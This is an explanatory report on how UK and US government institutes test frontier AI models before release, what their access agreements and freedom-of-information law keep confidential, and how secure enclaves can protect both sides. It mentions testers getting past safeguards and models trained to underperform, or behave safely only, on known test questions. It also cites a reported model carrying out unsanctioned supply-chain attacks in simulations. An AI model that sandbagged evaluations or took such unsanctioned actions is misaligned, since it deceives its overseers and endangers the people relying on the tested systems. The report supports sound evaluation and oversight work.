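# Confidentiality and Publication in Government Pre-Deployment Testing of Frontier AI Models

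## What do government AI institutes test before release, and who sees the results?

In pre-deployment testing, an outside body examines an AI model before its developer releases it to the public. Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, regularly test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, take part voluntarily. They give the testers early access to commercially sensitive products, and in return the testers keep much of the work confidential. Some findings later appear in public reports, while others stay with the developer and the government.

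### The British and American institutes

The UK institute began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team that ministers announced in April 2023. That November the government made it permanent and called it the AI Safety Institute. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Peter Kyle, then the minister in charge, announced its present name, the AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In a letter to a parliamentary committee chair ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote that "security" better described the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud. The change also brought a new team on criminal misuse, which works with the Home Office, according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

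The US institute, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement agency, has had three names. The government set it up as the US AI Safety Institute after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that he would turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). By October 2026 it had become CAISSI, because President Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI. ABC News, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported that it had no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

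Neither institute is a regulator. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) stated that the institute would not be responsible for release decisions and would not designate any system as "safe". Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has no legal power to compel access to models for testing and relies on developers' goodwill. The US institute's role is similar. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main point of contact in government for testing and collaborative research.

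Because the institutes lack this power, who sees their results matters more than it would for a regulator, which can order a manufacturer to fix a dangerous defect. An institute can only report the defect, so the response depends on who receives the report.

Several other countries have similar bodies, including Japan, Singapore, Canada, Australia and France, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten outside the UK. The British and American institutes have confirmed that they test unreleased models, and others may too.

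### How a test runs

Testing starts when a company offers an institute access to its model. In August 2024 the US institute signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI. Each was a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of how two parties will cooperate, which is often not legally binding. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* described them as a framework for receiving major new models before and after public release. By the time Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, the institute had renegotiated the earlier agreements to fit the new administration's priorities. In Britain, the leading companies promised the Prime Minister in 2023 that the taskforce would have priority access, and the institute sought the same terms when it took over from the taskforce.

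The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* gives a detailed account of what follows. The paper predates the institute's 2025 renaming and describes its approach as a pilot, so details may have changed since.

Much of the work happens before the model arrives. The staff look for systems likely to match or beat the best existing ones, using the amount of computing power used in training as one rough guide. They then design their experiments and draft the report, including the methods, the scoring rules, the general form of the results and the kind of headline claim to expect. They start setting up the model only after colleagues have reviewed and approved these plans. The staff compare this to preregistration in science, where researchers commit to a method before seeing any data. Scientists often file their plans in a public registry, but the institute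 sends its plans to its own research directors and outside advisers. This review can guard against careless analysis, but the public cannot use the plans to check whether a published result matches them.

Once access begins, the testers talk regularly with the developer's own evaluation team. They also start running tests, in three tiers of increasing effort.

The light tier consists of automated tests, mostly sets of questions on subjects such as chemistry or hacking. A second AI model grades the answers against an expert-written marking scheme. These tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. If they show a worrying rise in ability over earlier models, staff move to the standard tier, which adds one to two weeks of manual work. Testers try new ways to get past the model's safeguards (measures that stop it from giving harmful help, such as trained refusals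 and filters) and read through individual successes and failures. The elevated tier takes several weeks and adds full red-teaming, in which specialists probe the model for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. It can also include human uplift studies, which measure whether people do a task better with the model than with ordinary tools like internet search.

In some tests in these tiers, the model acts as an agent. Staff connect it to software tools and give it a multi-step task, often a "capture the flag" exercise in which it must find data hidden in a target computer system. For comparison, whatever the test format, staff give the same tests to models already on sale, or to human experts or novices.

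Testing a model that triggered every tier in turn would take a month or more, and the developer decides when to launch. Testers are therefore most likely to run out of time on the models that most need a long examination. The staff were considering doing most of the testing on an earlier "proxy" model close to the final one, though they had not settled how close it would have to be. They also acknowledged that a light test might miss an ability that a deeper test would have found, in which case nobody would run the deeper test, so a low score is weak evidence of safety. The staff wrote that they had "a long way to go" before they could claim to extract as much from a model as a determined user might.

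The institute then reports to the developer, ideally before launch. The developer might respond by strengthening a filter against a particular attack or retraining the model where it complied with a plainly harmful request. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the UK institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment tests, citing the annual report of the institute's own department. The developer decides whether and when to release the model. After that, the public sometimes sees no account of the test. In other cases the institute publishes one, as the two institutes did in their joint reports in 2024, or the developer includes one in the system card, the document that describes a model and its safety tests at release.

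### Kinds of access, and what each gives away

Testers can learn a good deal from the ordinary interface, which gives them the same responses a customer would get after launch. This access shows them that the model exists, what it can do and roughly when it will launch. A rival could benefit from knowing these things early, but they stop being secret on the day of release, when anyone can open an account and try the model.

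Safeguards hide a model's underlying abilities from testers who use the ordinary interface. If a model refuses a question about growing a pathogen, the tester learns that the refusal works on that wording, but not whether the model could have answered correctly or what harm might follow if somebody got around the refusal. The UK institute's staff therefore ask for a "helpful only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse, alongside the version meant for the public. They also want to be able to switch the filters on and off. By comparing the versions, they can see how much of the protection comes from the safeguards and how much from the model's lack of ability.

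American testers work in a similar way. Developers "frequently" give them models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The testers therefore see a version of the model that the developer never intends to sell. Their tests also produce a record of which attacks defeat the safeguards, which stays dangerous after launch because the same attacks may work on the public version.

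Fine-tuning access goes further by letting testers give a finished model extra training on chosen examples, to find out what a skilled group could do by adapting it. The adapted model can be more dangerous than the one the developer handed over, as the UK staff acknowledge, and it must also be kept secure.

The last kind of access is to information. The UK institute's staff ask the developer how it gets the best performance out of the model, which safeguards it plans to use, and what its internal tests found. The answers reveal know-how that a product launch would not. The staff's list does not include details of the training data or the model's weights, which are its numerical parameters. Sharing either would reveal still more, and anyone who obtained the weights, including a competitor or a foreign government, could run a copy of the model on suitable hardware.

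Testers also have information to protect. A developer that recorded the institute's test questions could train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident, and a high score would then mean very little. The UK staff therefore want guarantees that developers will not log their prompts, and they look for ways to explain a result without revealing the full method. Some of their questions also draw on sensitive knowledge about weapons or particular hostile groups.

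### Four audiences for one result

The developer normally gets the results first and in the most practical detail, because only it can change the model before launch. It may not get all of them, though. When the UK staff wrote their account, they were still working out how to tell a company about a finding that touched on national security.

Other parts of government see a different selection of results. In the United States, evaluators from across the government can take part in the tests, and some of the work can take place in classified settings. The TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists from several agencies, gives regular feedback. The White House may now see findings too. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in a November 2026 story carried by ABC News, that the institute's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials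 could alter or mute the findings. In Britain, the 2023 founding paper promised policymakers up-to-date information and relied on defence and security specialists to help assess the risks. Within the UK institute, staff belong to groups with named members, and each group sees only the material it needs for its work.

Allied institutes may also see test results. Under the American agreements of 2024, the US institute was to work closely with its British partner in giving developers feedback, and the two had already begun joint testing. The UK government's founding paper also proposed sharing test outcomes with other countries where a model would be sold, if this could be done safely. A minister repeated the promise in general terms on 24 February 2025, telling Parliament that the UK institute's research would be shared with allies (Parallel Parliament, 2025). These arrangements depend on politics.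 According to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), the Trump administration at one point asked American developers not to give new models to the UK institute before release, but had dropped the request by October 2026.

The public sees results last and sees the least of them. The founding paper included the phrase "publicly accountable evaluations" and listed the public among those with whom the institute would share its findings "appropriately", a word that left it a great deal of discretion. When the institute gave its account of early testing, it had published results for four models from major companies and had also carried out several pre-deployment tests. The US institute had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but later that year it stopped publishing reports on how particular models performed.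 It still issues guidance on method. NIST, for example, is taking public comments until February 2027 on a draft about measuring uplift. Whether the public will see test results is less clear. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that when the White House finished designing a set of voluntary hacking tests in August 2026, the official who announced them did not immediately explain how the government would report the results.

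The public may not learn that some tests took place. The UK institute gives each company and each pre-deployment exercise its own code name, so that a stray message does not reveal a forthcoming product. Some of the models in the American total had not been released when NIST announced the figure, so no launch had prompted outsiders to ask about them.

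## What do the access agreements and the law keep confidential?

Most of the agreements that let the two institutes test unreleased models have never been made public. The UK government has published three memoranda with developers, but they are not legally binding and contain no confidentiality clause. Freedom of information laws in both countries let anyone request test records, but exemptions for national security and commercial secrets may cover many of them.

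### The American agreements

No official or leaked copies of the August 2024 memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic appear to have surfaced, so outsiders know them only through NIST's announcement. The announcement describes early access to models and joint research on evaluating capabilities and risks and reducing those risks. It does not mention confidentiality, how long the memoranda last or who may publish the results.

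Even a copy would no longer show the current terms, because the agreements were later renegotiated. In May 2026 a spokesperson said that the two partnerships "reflect updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, but NIST did not identify the changed clauses.

The institute has not released its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI either. Its announcement of 5 May 2026 mentions information-sharing but does not promise public reports. Six days later, Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department's link to the announcement had stopped working. The link later redirected to the institute's website.

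Without the texts, outsiders cannot tell whether the agreements are legally binding. A separate non-disclosure agreement would create legal duties even if the memoranda do not. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the institute is allowed to pass a developer's information to the White House office that its staff have reportedly begun reporting to.

In practice, both the institutes and the companies have published results. The institutes issued their joint reports in 2024. In September 2025, NIST (2025) referred readers to blog posts in which OpenAI and Anthropic described what the government's testers had found and the security improvements the companies had made in response.

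One NIST testing agreement is public, but it belongs to a different programme and the frontier agreements may not resemble it. The *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement* prohibits NIST from redistributing a provider's proprietary software and data without authorisation. NIST must delete them within 60 days of the project's end, but may keep one secure copy to prove compliance. The provider may also record the test logs. The UK institute's staff want developers not to log their prompts, so a frontier agreement would need a different clause on logging.

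### Classified tests

The US institute set up the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce in November 2024 with members from the departments of Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services. NIST has not specified whether the taskforce itself runs the classified tests that the May 2026 agreements allow.

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024), a related agreement that is public in full, shows more clearly how such work can be divided. It covers joint work by the Energy and Commerce departments on evaluating AI models, and they finished signing it a week before the OpenAI and Anthropic announcement. Commerce, acting through NIST, negotiates with companies for access on behalf of both departments. Energy leads classified and unclassified tests for nuclear and radiological threats, and it also tests for chemical and biological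 threats. Commerce leads unclassified tests for a wider range of dangers, including cyber-attacks and loss of control over AI systems.

Commerce staff learn the classified results only if they have security clearance and need to know them. An official who writes a public report on a model might therefore not know the most serious finding about it, and would then be unable to include it even if the institute wanted to be open.

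The two departments agreed to mark sensitive information before sharing it. If proprietary information needs more protection, their lawyers are to negotiate a further agreement that limits its distribution. The memorandum is not legally binding, and either department can leave with 30 days' notice. Its publicity clauses concern the partnership, including joint press releases, and no clause covers publishing test results.

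### The British agreements

The UK government has published its memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. DSIT, the institute's parent department, is the government party to each. The memoranda mainly cover using AI in public services, supporting science and attracting investment, with a short passage on the institute's work.

In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (February 2025), the parties agreed to continue their research on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (July 2025), cooperation "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information. Neither memorandum contains a specific promise of access before release.

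The December agreement, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), is more definite. The company is to give the institute "priority technical access to its frontier models" for the memorandum's 36-month term, but the text does not define "priority" or set a minimum period before launch. Its data-handling clause covers privacy law and personal data, not test results.

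All three memoranda are voluntary and "not legally binding". They are also "without prejudice to" binding agreements, so they leave any such agreements unaffected. This is standard legal wording and does not prove that other contracts exist. Still, a company that hands over an unreleased model would ordinarily want enforceable terms, which would be in a contract the public has not seen.

Google DeepMind may also have signed a second memorandum. On the day the government published the general one, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) announced a memorandum focused on "foundational security and safety research". The institute (AISI) also referred to a "new research MOU" on its *Blog*. The published text covers schools and laboratories as well as security research, so the announcements may refer to a separate document.

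Only announcements of Microsoft's agreements are available. AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* is a notice of a few sentences that describes research on evaluating dangerous capabilities, testing safeguards and studying how chatbots affect people in sensitive situations, and refers readers to Microsoft for more. In *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, which covers its agreements with both institutes, Microsoft promises that "we will share what we learn", but gives no date and does not say whether this includes test results on its own models.

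The agreement between the two institutes, dated 1 April 2024, is public only in summary. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), they intended to develop a shared approach to testing, run at least one joint exercise on a publicly available model, and exchange information. They would do so "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". A developer's contract with one institute could therefore stop that institute from passing information to the other. The UK institute's blog also listed shared access to models among the terms, which the government's summary leaves out.

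A later agreement between the two governments, the Technology Prosperity Deal of September 2025, includes a clause on the institutes. The clause, in the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*, commits both governments to advancing the partnership through work on measurement standards, better understanding of the most advanced models and staff exchanges, but does not cover the release of findings. Britain's 2026 agreement with Australia also provides for sharing information on AI capabilities, risks and testing practices, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026).

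### The UK institute's publication policy

The UK AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) states that "details of AISI's methodology are kept confidential to prevent the risk of manipulation". The institute aimed to publish "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive or national security information.

The policy is an aim, so the institute can withhold all information about a particular test without violating the policy. It does not define "sensitive," which could cover material that is neither a company secret nor a security matter. It also does not specify who chooses which portion to publish, whether a developer can object, or whether the institute will tell readers when it has left something out.

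The institute has since become more open about its methods. It released its testing software, Inspect, in April 2024 and a collection of tests for it that November. These let outsiders see how the institute can run and score a test, although it can still keep private the questions it asks a particular model.

### American freedom of information law

The US institute belongs to a federal agency, so the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) applies to its records. Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) states that agencies must disclose requested records unless another law forbids their release or releasing them would harm an interest that a specific exemption protects. The nonprofit sought the White House's framework for reviewing models before release. The administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The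 Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Four of the Act's nine exemptions are especially relevant to model testing. Exemption 1 applies to information that officials have properly classified under an executive order to protect national defence or foreign policy. It would cover the classified tests described above. Officials cannot use it to withhold an unclassified result merely because the result is alarming or awkward.

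Exemption 4 protects trade secrets, as well as privileged or confidential commercial or financial information that an agency obtained from an outside person or company. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that business information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. Many lower courts had previously required evidence that release would cause substantial competitive harm. An access agreement could provide that assurance of privacy, so even a legally nonbinding memorandum might strengthen the case for withholding a developer's information.

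The words "obtained from" also matter because government staff produce the test scores, while a developer's description of its safeguards clearly comes from the developer. In a 2010 case brought by Bloomberg, a federal appeals court ordered the Federal Reserve to release details of its emergency loans, partly because the Fed had generated that information and had not obtained it from the borrowers. A requester could make the same argument about a test score. The agency might reply that the score reveals something confidential about the model, and no court appears to have settled the question for AI tests.

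FOIA exemptions usually allow an agency to withhold a record but don't require it to. The Trade Secrets Act largely removes that choice for trade secrets and confidential business information. A federal employee who discloses such information without legal authority risks a fine, up to a year in prison and dismissal. The federal appeals court in Washington has interpreted the Act as covering at least everything under FOIA's Exemption 4. Staff at the US institute therefore cannot publish a developer's secrets just because they think the public ought to know, though the developer can consent to publication.

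Exemption 3 of the Freedom of Information Act applies when another statute protects the information. That statute must either leave the agency no discretion over withholding or set particular criteria for withholding or specify the types of material to be withheld. The law on cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) is one example. Under a CRADA, a federal laboratory such as NIST contributes staff, equipment or expertise, but no money, to joint work with an outside partner.

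Under CRADA law, the laboratory must not disclose trade secrets or confidential commercial information that it receives from the partner, and this duty has no fixed end date. The laboratory may also withhold results of the joint work for up to five years after they are produced, if they would have counted as confidential had they come from the partner. This protection can cover results that government staff produced themselves, which Exemption 4 does not. Five years would be longer than most frontier models remain commercially important.

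It is unclear whether developers' agreements with the US institute qualify for this protection. NIST describes the institute's agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit, as a CRADA, but it called the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic memoranda of understanding and the May 2026 ones "agreements". An agreement's name does not determine its legal status, and the texts that might are not public.

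Exemption 5 covers letters and memoranda within or between agencies that a private party could not obtain in a lawsuit against the government. It protects legal advice and, for 25 years, the drafts and recommendations that officials exchange before a decision. Comments from the TRAINS Taskforce on a draft report could fall under it. Purely factual material generally does not, so a table of scores is harder to withhold on this ground than a recommendation based on those scores. Feedback sent to a developer is also harder to withhold under the exemption because the developer is outside the government.

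Several rules limit an agency's use of these exemptions. Since 2016, it has generally had to foresee actual harm to the protected interest before withholding a record. The White House Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD, 2026) reports that it confirms in its response letters that it has considered this standard. An agency must also release the non-exempt parts of a record unless they are "inextricably intertwined" with exempt ones, as a federal court in Colorado explained in a ruling published by U.S. Courts. In a lawsuit, a requester can seek a Vaughn index, which describes each withheld record and the reason for withholding it. A judge can then order the agency to release anything it withheld improperly.

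Even an index requires the agency to admit that it has the records. If that admission itself would harm a protected interest, the agency may refuse to confirm or deny that the records exist. This could prevent a requester from learning that an unannounced model was tested.

### British freedom of information law

The UK institute is part of a government department, so the Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to it. Section 24 exempts information when withholding it is necessary to safeguard national security. A minister can sign a certificate as conclusive evidence that this is necessary, subject to appeal to a tribunal. Section 23 separately exempts information that comes from or relates to security bodies such as GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency.

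Section 41 covers information that the government obtained from someone else, if releasing it would be a breach of confidence for which that person or another could sue. Test results that the institute's own staff produce do not obviously meet these conditions, but a developer's answers about its safeguards could. In a 2006 case over an airport agreement between Derry City Council and Ryanair, the Information Tribunal found that a contract negotiated by both sides was not information that the council had "obtained" from the airline. By that reasoning, the government could not use section 41 to withhold a whole access contract, although parts of it might reveal confidential information from the developer.

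Section 43 protects trade secrets and information whose release would prejudice, or be likely to prejudice, anyone's commercial interests. It could apply to a poor test result as well as to technical know-how, because bad publicity can reduce a company's sales.

But even when section 24 or section 43 applies, officials can withhold information only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. Section 41 has no separate test of this kind, but the public interest still matters because it can be a defence to a claim for breach of confidence. A requester who disagrees can complain to the Information Commissioner, who can order disclosure, and either side can appeal to a tribunal. American law has no equivalent balancing test for Exemption 4, so a requester in Britain is better placed to argue that the safety of a widely used model outweighs its developer's commercial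 interests.

### What developers promise in their own frameworks

Developers make separate promises in their safety frameworks, which set out how they will identify and control catastrophic risks. Some of these promises cover communication with governments. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic promised to notify a relevant US government body if a model needed stronger protections than the company's baseline. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework was less firm. The company aimed to share information with the appropriate authorities if one of its models reached a critical capability level and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. That information might include evaluation results, subject to confidentiality.

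Anthropic defined more clearly when its promise applied, but a notice that a model has crossed a threshold can contain much less than the results behind it. Under both policies, the company itself judged whether its model had reached the threshold. Both companies have since revised their frameworks.

Such discretion is common in companies' safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Most of the frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and often did not make clear who had the final decision. Some later versions weakened commitments without clearly explaining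 why. The scores cover risk management as a whole and measure what companies have written down, so they do not directly measure how much a company shares with governments.

Vague wording also weakens the laws that rely on these frameworks. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and provides for fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. If a company has promised only to consider telling a government about a result, it would be hard to show that the company broke that promise.

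### The agreements compared

Few of the available texts and announcements address who may publish test results. The table lists the main agreements, including those between governments that affect how test information can be shared.

| Date | Parties | Is the text public? | Who may publish test results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2024 | UK and US institutes | Summary only | Not specified in the summary; information-sharing depends on national laws and contracts |
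| August 2024 | US Energy and Commerce departments | Yes | No clause on this |
| August 2024, renegotiated by May 2026 | US institute and Anthropic | No | Unknown; both sides have published findings |
| August 2024, renegotiated by May 2026 | US institute and OpenAI | No | Unknown; both sides have published findings |
| 13 February 2025 | DSIT and Anthropic | Yes | No clause on this |
| 21 July 2025 (publication) | DSIT and OpenAI | Yes | No clause on this |
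| September 2025 | UK and US governments (Technology Prosperity Deal) | Yes | Not covered by the clause on the institutes |
| 11 December 2025 (publication) | DSIT and Google DeepMind | Yes | No clause on this |
| 11 December 2025 (announcement) | UK institute and Google DeepMind (research memorandum, possibly separate) | Announcements only | Unknown |
| 5 May 2026 | US institute and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Announcement only | Unknown |
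| 5 May 2026 | UK institute and Microsoft | Announcements only | Unknown; Microsoft makes a general promise to share what it learns |
| 25 May 2026 (publication) | UK and Australian governments | Overview only | Unknown |

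## Which reasons for secrecy hold up, and can testing avoid the need for it?

The law lets an institute withhold a great deal, but whether withholding is justified depends on what disclosure would damage and how long the damage would last. Institutes and developers have five main reasons for secrecy: to protect trade secrets, to keep test questions unseen, to avoid helping someone cause harm, to avoid exposing unfixed weaknesses, and to keep developers cooperating.

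It also depends on what the institute would disclose. A report can contain a result (the model answered 60 of 100 questions correctly), a method (how the testers posed the questions and marked the answers) and details (the questions, answers and attacks themselves). *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's industry department (ISED) for an international network of AI institutes, advises evaluators to publish as much as they safely can. It adds that the reasons to withhold information typically concern the design of a test.

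### Trade secrets in an unreleased model

A model's abilities stop being secret at launch, but its weights and the code that runs them stay valuable long afterwards. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) know of no outside tester who has received a readable copy of a frontier model's weights so that the test questions could stay secret.

An ordinary score published on the day of release gives rivals nothing they could not find out themselves. A score for the "helpful only" version, which the public cannot use, gives them new information, but a percentage is little help in building an equally good model. A report can leave out the weights, the running code and the design of the safeguards without losing its main findings. Trade secrecy is therefore a good reason to withhold a result before release but a poor one afterwards.

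If an institute publishes results only when a model is released, the public will never see the results for a model that the developer cancels or uses only inside the company. The institute could avoid this by publishing after a fixed period, if necessary without naming the developer.

### Test questions that developers could train on

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares a model that has seen its test questions to a student who saw the exam paper in advance. Such leaks are common with ordinary AI tests. According to a summary of the research by Trask, Messing and colleagues, Xu and colleagues (2024) found strong evidence that test data had leaked into the training of about half of the 31 models they examined. Schaeffer and colleagues (2026) found that such leaks inflate scores, more so in larger models. Neither finding shows that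 a developer has trained on a government institute's private questions, though outsiders would struggle to detect it if one had.

Safety tests carry a further risk, because a developer may want its model to score low on a dangerous ability. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) notes that a developer who knew the questions could train a model to underperform on them, or to behave safely only on them. The UK institute's 2024 policy of keeping its methods confidential is based on the same concern about manipulation.

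When test questions are secret, nobody outside the institute can check that they measure what it says they measure, or that the marking is fair. To reduce this problem without revealing the real questions, ISED suggests that evaluators describe how they built and checked them, publish invented examples, and state the uncertainty around each score. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87 may not be better.

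This reason lasts as long as the institute wants to reuse the questions. It could publish an old set after replacing it. MLCommons, which runs AI benchmarks, keeps prompts in reserve so that it can rotate them, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Developers can still use old questions to generate similar ones for training, so ISED recommends withholding a large proportion.

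The argument supports keeping the questions and parts of the method secret, but it supports keeping scores secret only where a developer can take the same test repeatedly. Trask, Messing and colleagues cite a company that tried 27 private versions of its models on a public leaderboard and then published the best performer. MINT Research identifies the company as Meta. A developer could do the same with a secret test if the institute supplied scores on demand.

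### Findings that would help someone cause harm

Some test materials are dangerous in themselves. A question set about biological weapons may include correct answers written by experts. A log of successful attacks on a model's safeguards would give criminals what ISED calls "a step-by-step adversarial playbook". Such details can justify permanent secrecy, because instructions for making a weapon remain dangerous.

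The argument is much weaker for results. In February 2024 AISI reported that the accuracy of a set of models on 101 microbiology questions had risen from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023, and that users could break a model's safeguards immediately with basic prompting. Readers could see that models were improving fast and that their safeguards were weak, without the institute having to publish the questions or the prompts.

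A bare result can still give an attacker some help. An attacker who learns that a particular model gives good advice on a dangerous task, or that its filters fail within hours, knows which product to try. The White House also cited security in halting the American reports in 2026. But attackers can already try the models on sale, so the extra help is usually small, and an institute can reduce it by describing the finding in broad terms or by waiting until the developer has strengthened the safeguards. The result stops being useful to an attacker once the developer fixes or withdraws the model.

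An institute can share evidence with others even if it never makes that evidence public. ISED recommends giving trusted bodies, such as governments and other institutes, more sensitive material than the public gets, and giving developers the detailed findings they need to fix problems. An allied institute could then check a finding about weapons, even though journalists and academics could not.

### Weaknesses that nobody has fixed yet

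When security researchers find a flaw that they cannot safely publish, they routinely tell the software's maintainers, wait for a repair and then describe the flaw. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with flaws found by Mythos Preview, a model that *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) calls "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". The model had found several flaws in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, and combined them into an attack that gave an ordinary user complete control of a machine. Anthropic described the attack after the maintainers had repaired the flaws, and promised to reveal many other flaws once they were fixed.

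An institute could treat a serious weakness in an AI model the same way, reporting immediately that it exists and withholding only the details an attacker would need. Publishing those details later would benefit both the developer and the public, since early publication would put users at risk.

Deciding when the delay should end is harder. A software patch usually removes the faulty code, but a new filter on an AI model may block one wording of an attack and miss a slightly different one. An institute that waited for a complete fix might wait forever, and the developer would have little reason to hurry. Software researchers often set a deadline and publish when it passes, even if no fix is ready. If a weakness could lead to mass harm, an institute might have to keep the details secret past the deadline, but it could announce then that the weakness had not been fixed.

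### The fear of losing access

Developers can refuse to take part in testing, and an institute that embarrassed them might lose its access. The public would also lose, because fewer models would get an outside check and developers would learn of fewer weaknesses before launch. Institutes also get much deeper access than ordinary customers do. In its account of one hacking exercise, UK AISI says it could switch off the developers' filters because it was a "trusted testing partner".

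Unlike the others, this argument holds for as long as access is voluntary, and it applies to the results themselves, especially bad ones. If readers knew that an institute withheld embarrassing results, they could not take its silence about a model as reassurance.

The fear may also be exaggerated. In September 2026 UK AISI published a post titled "GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations". (A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people rely on.) The title names OpenAI's product and its fault. Dependence on developers has therefore not prevented all unwelcome publicity, though one post cannot show how often the institute has held something back.

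A legal duty to take part would remove this reason for secrecy. Illinois has gone part of the way with SB 315, signed in July 2026. According to MINT Research, from 2028 the law requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries. It concerns private auditors, so it does not give a government institute a right to test models.

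### How each side can hide its secrets from the other

Testing also puts one side's secrets at risk before there is any result to publish. If the institute sends its questions to the developer's servers, the developer can read them. If the developer sends its weights to the institute, it loses control over its most valuable asset. Testers and developers have mostly relied on contracts and promises, such as the guarantees against logging that the UK institute seeks, and neither side can easily check that the other has kept them.

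A secure enclave, which is hardware that runs agreed code on data the machine's operator cannot read, could replace some of these promises. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so an engineer at the data centre who inspected the memory could not read it. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops.

The two sides also need to know what software will handle their secrets. As each layer of software loads, the system computes its hash, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters the software. The chip signs the hashes with a key derived from secret numbers the manufacturer built into it, producing a record called an attestation. Each side compares the hashes in the attestation with those of the software it has approved, and sends its data only if they match.

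The protection still requires some trust. It would fail if the manufacturer's secret numbers leaked, or if the manufacturer and the cloud company worked together to defeat it. Earlier secure chips also had flaws, including side channels, which let an attacker infer a secret from clues such as how long a calculation takes.

### The 2024 trial

In 2024 OpenMined, which writes software for joint work on confidential data, tried out an enclave with staff from the UK institute and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes the steps.

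Each side first set up its own server and loaded it with the asset it wanted to protect and a fake version in the same format. Anthropic's asset was a model, and the institute's was a set of biology questions and answers. A researcher could use the fakes to write and correct the test code without touching the real material.

The researcher then submitted the code, with rules for how it could use the two assets and who would receive the output. Staff at Anthropic and at the institute separately reviewed the code and the rules, and signed them. A shared log recorded each action so that both organizations could check it.

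The next step was attestation of the enclave, which ran on a Microsoft cloud machine with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100 AI chip. Microsoft and NVIDIA each ran a service that checked the signed hashes, and either side could also query the services directly to confirm that the enclave was running the software that side expected.

After both sides gave final approval, the model and the questions were sent over an encrypted connection to the enclave, which ran the approved code. As the rules specified, only the researcher who had started the job received the output. The enclave then erased its contents and shut down.

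Anthropic never saw the questions and the institute never saw the weights, but each side learned something about the other's material. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) points out that Anthropic could read the institute's test code. The researcher could see the model's whole architecture, meaning how its parts fit together, which a company would normally want to hide.

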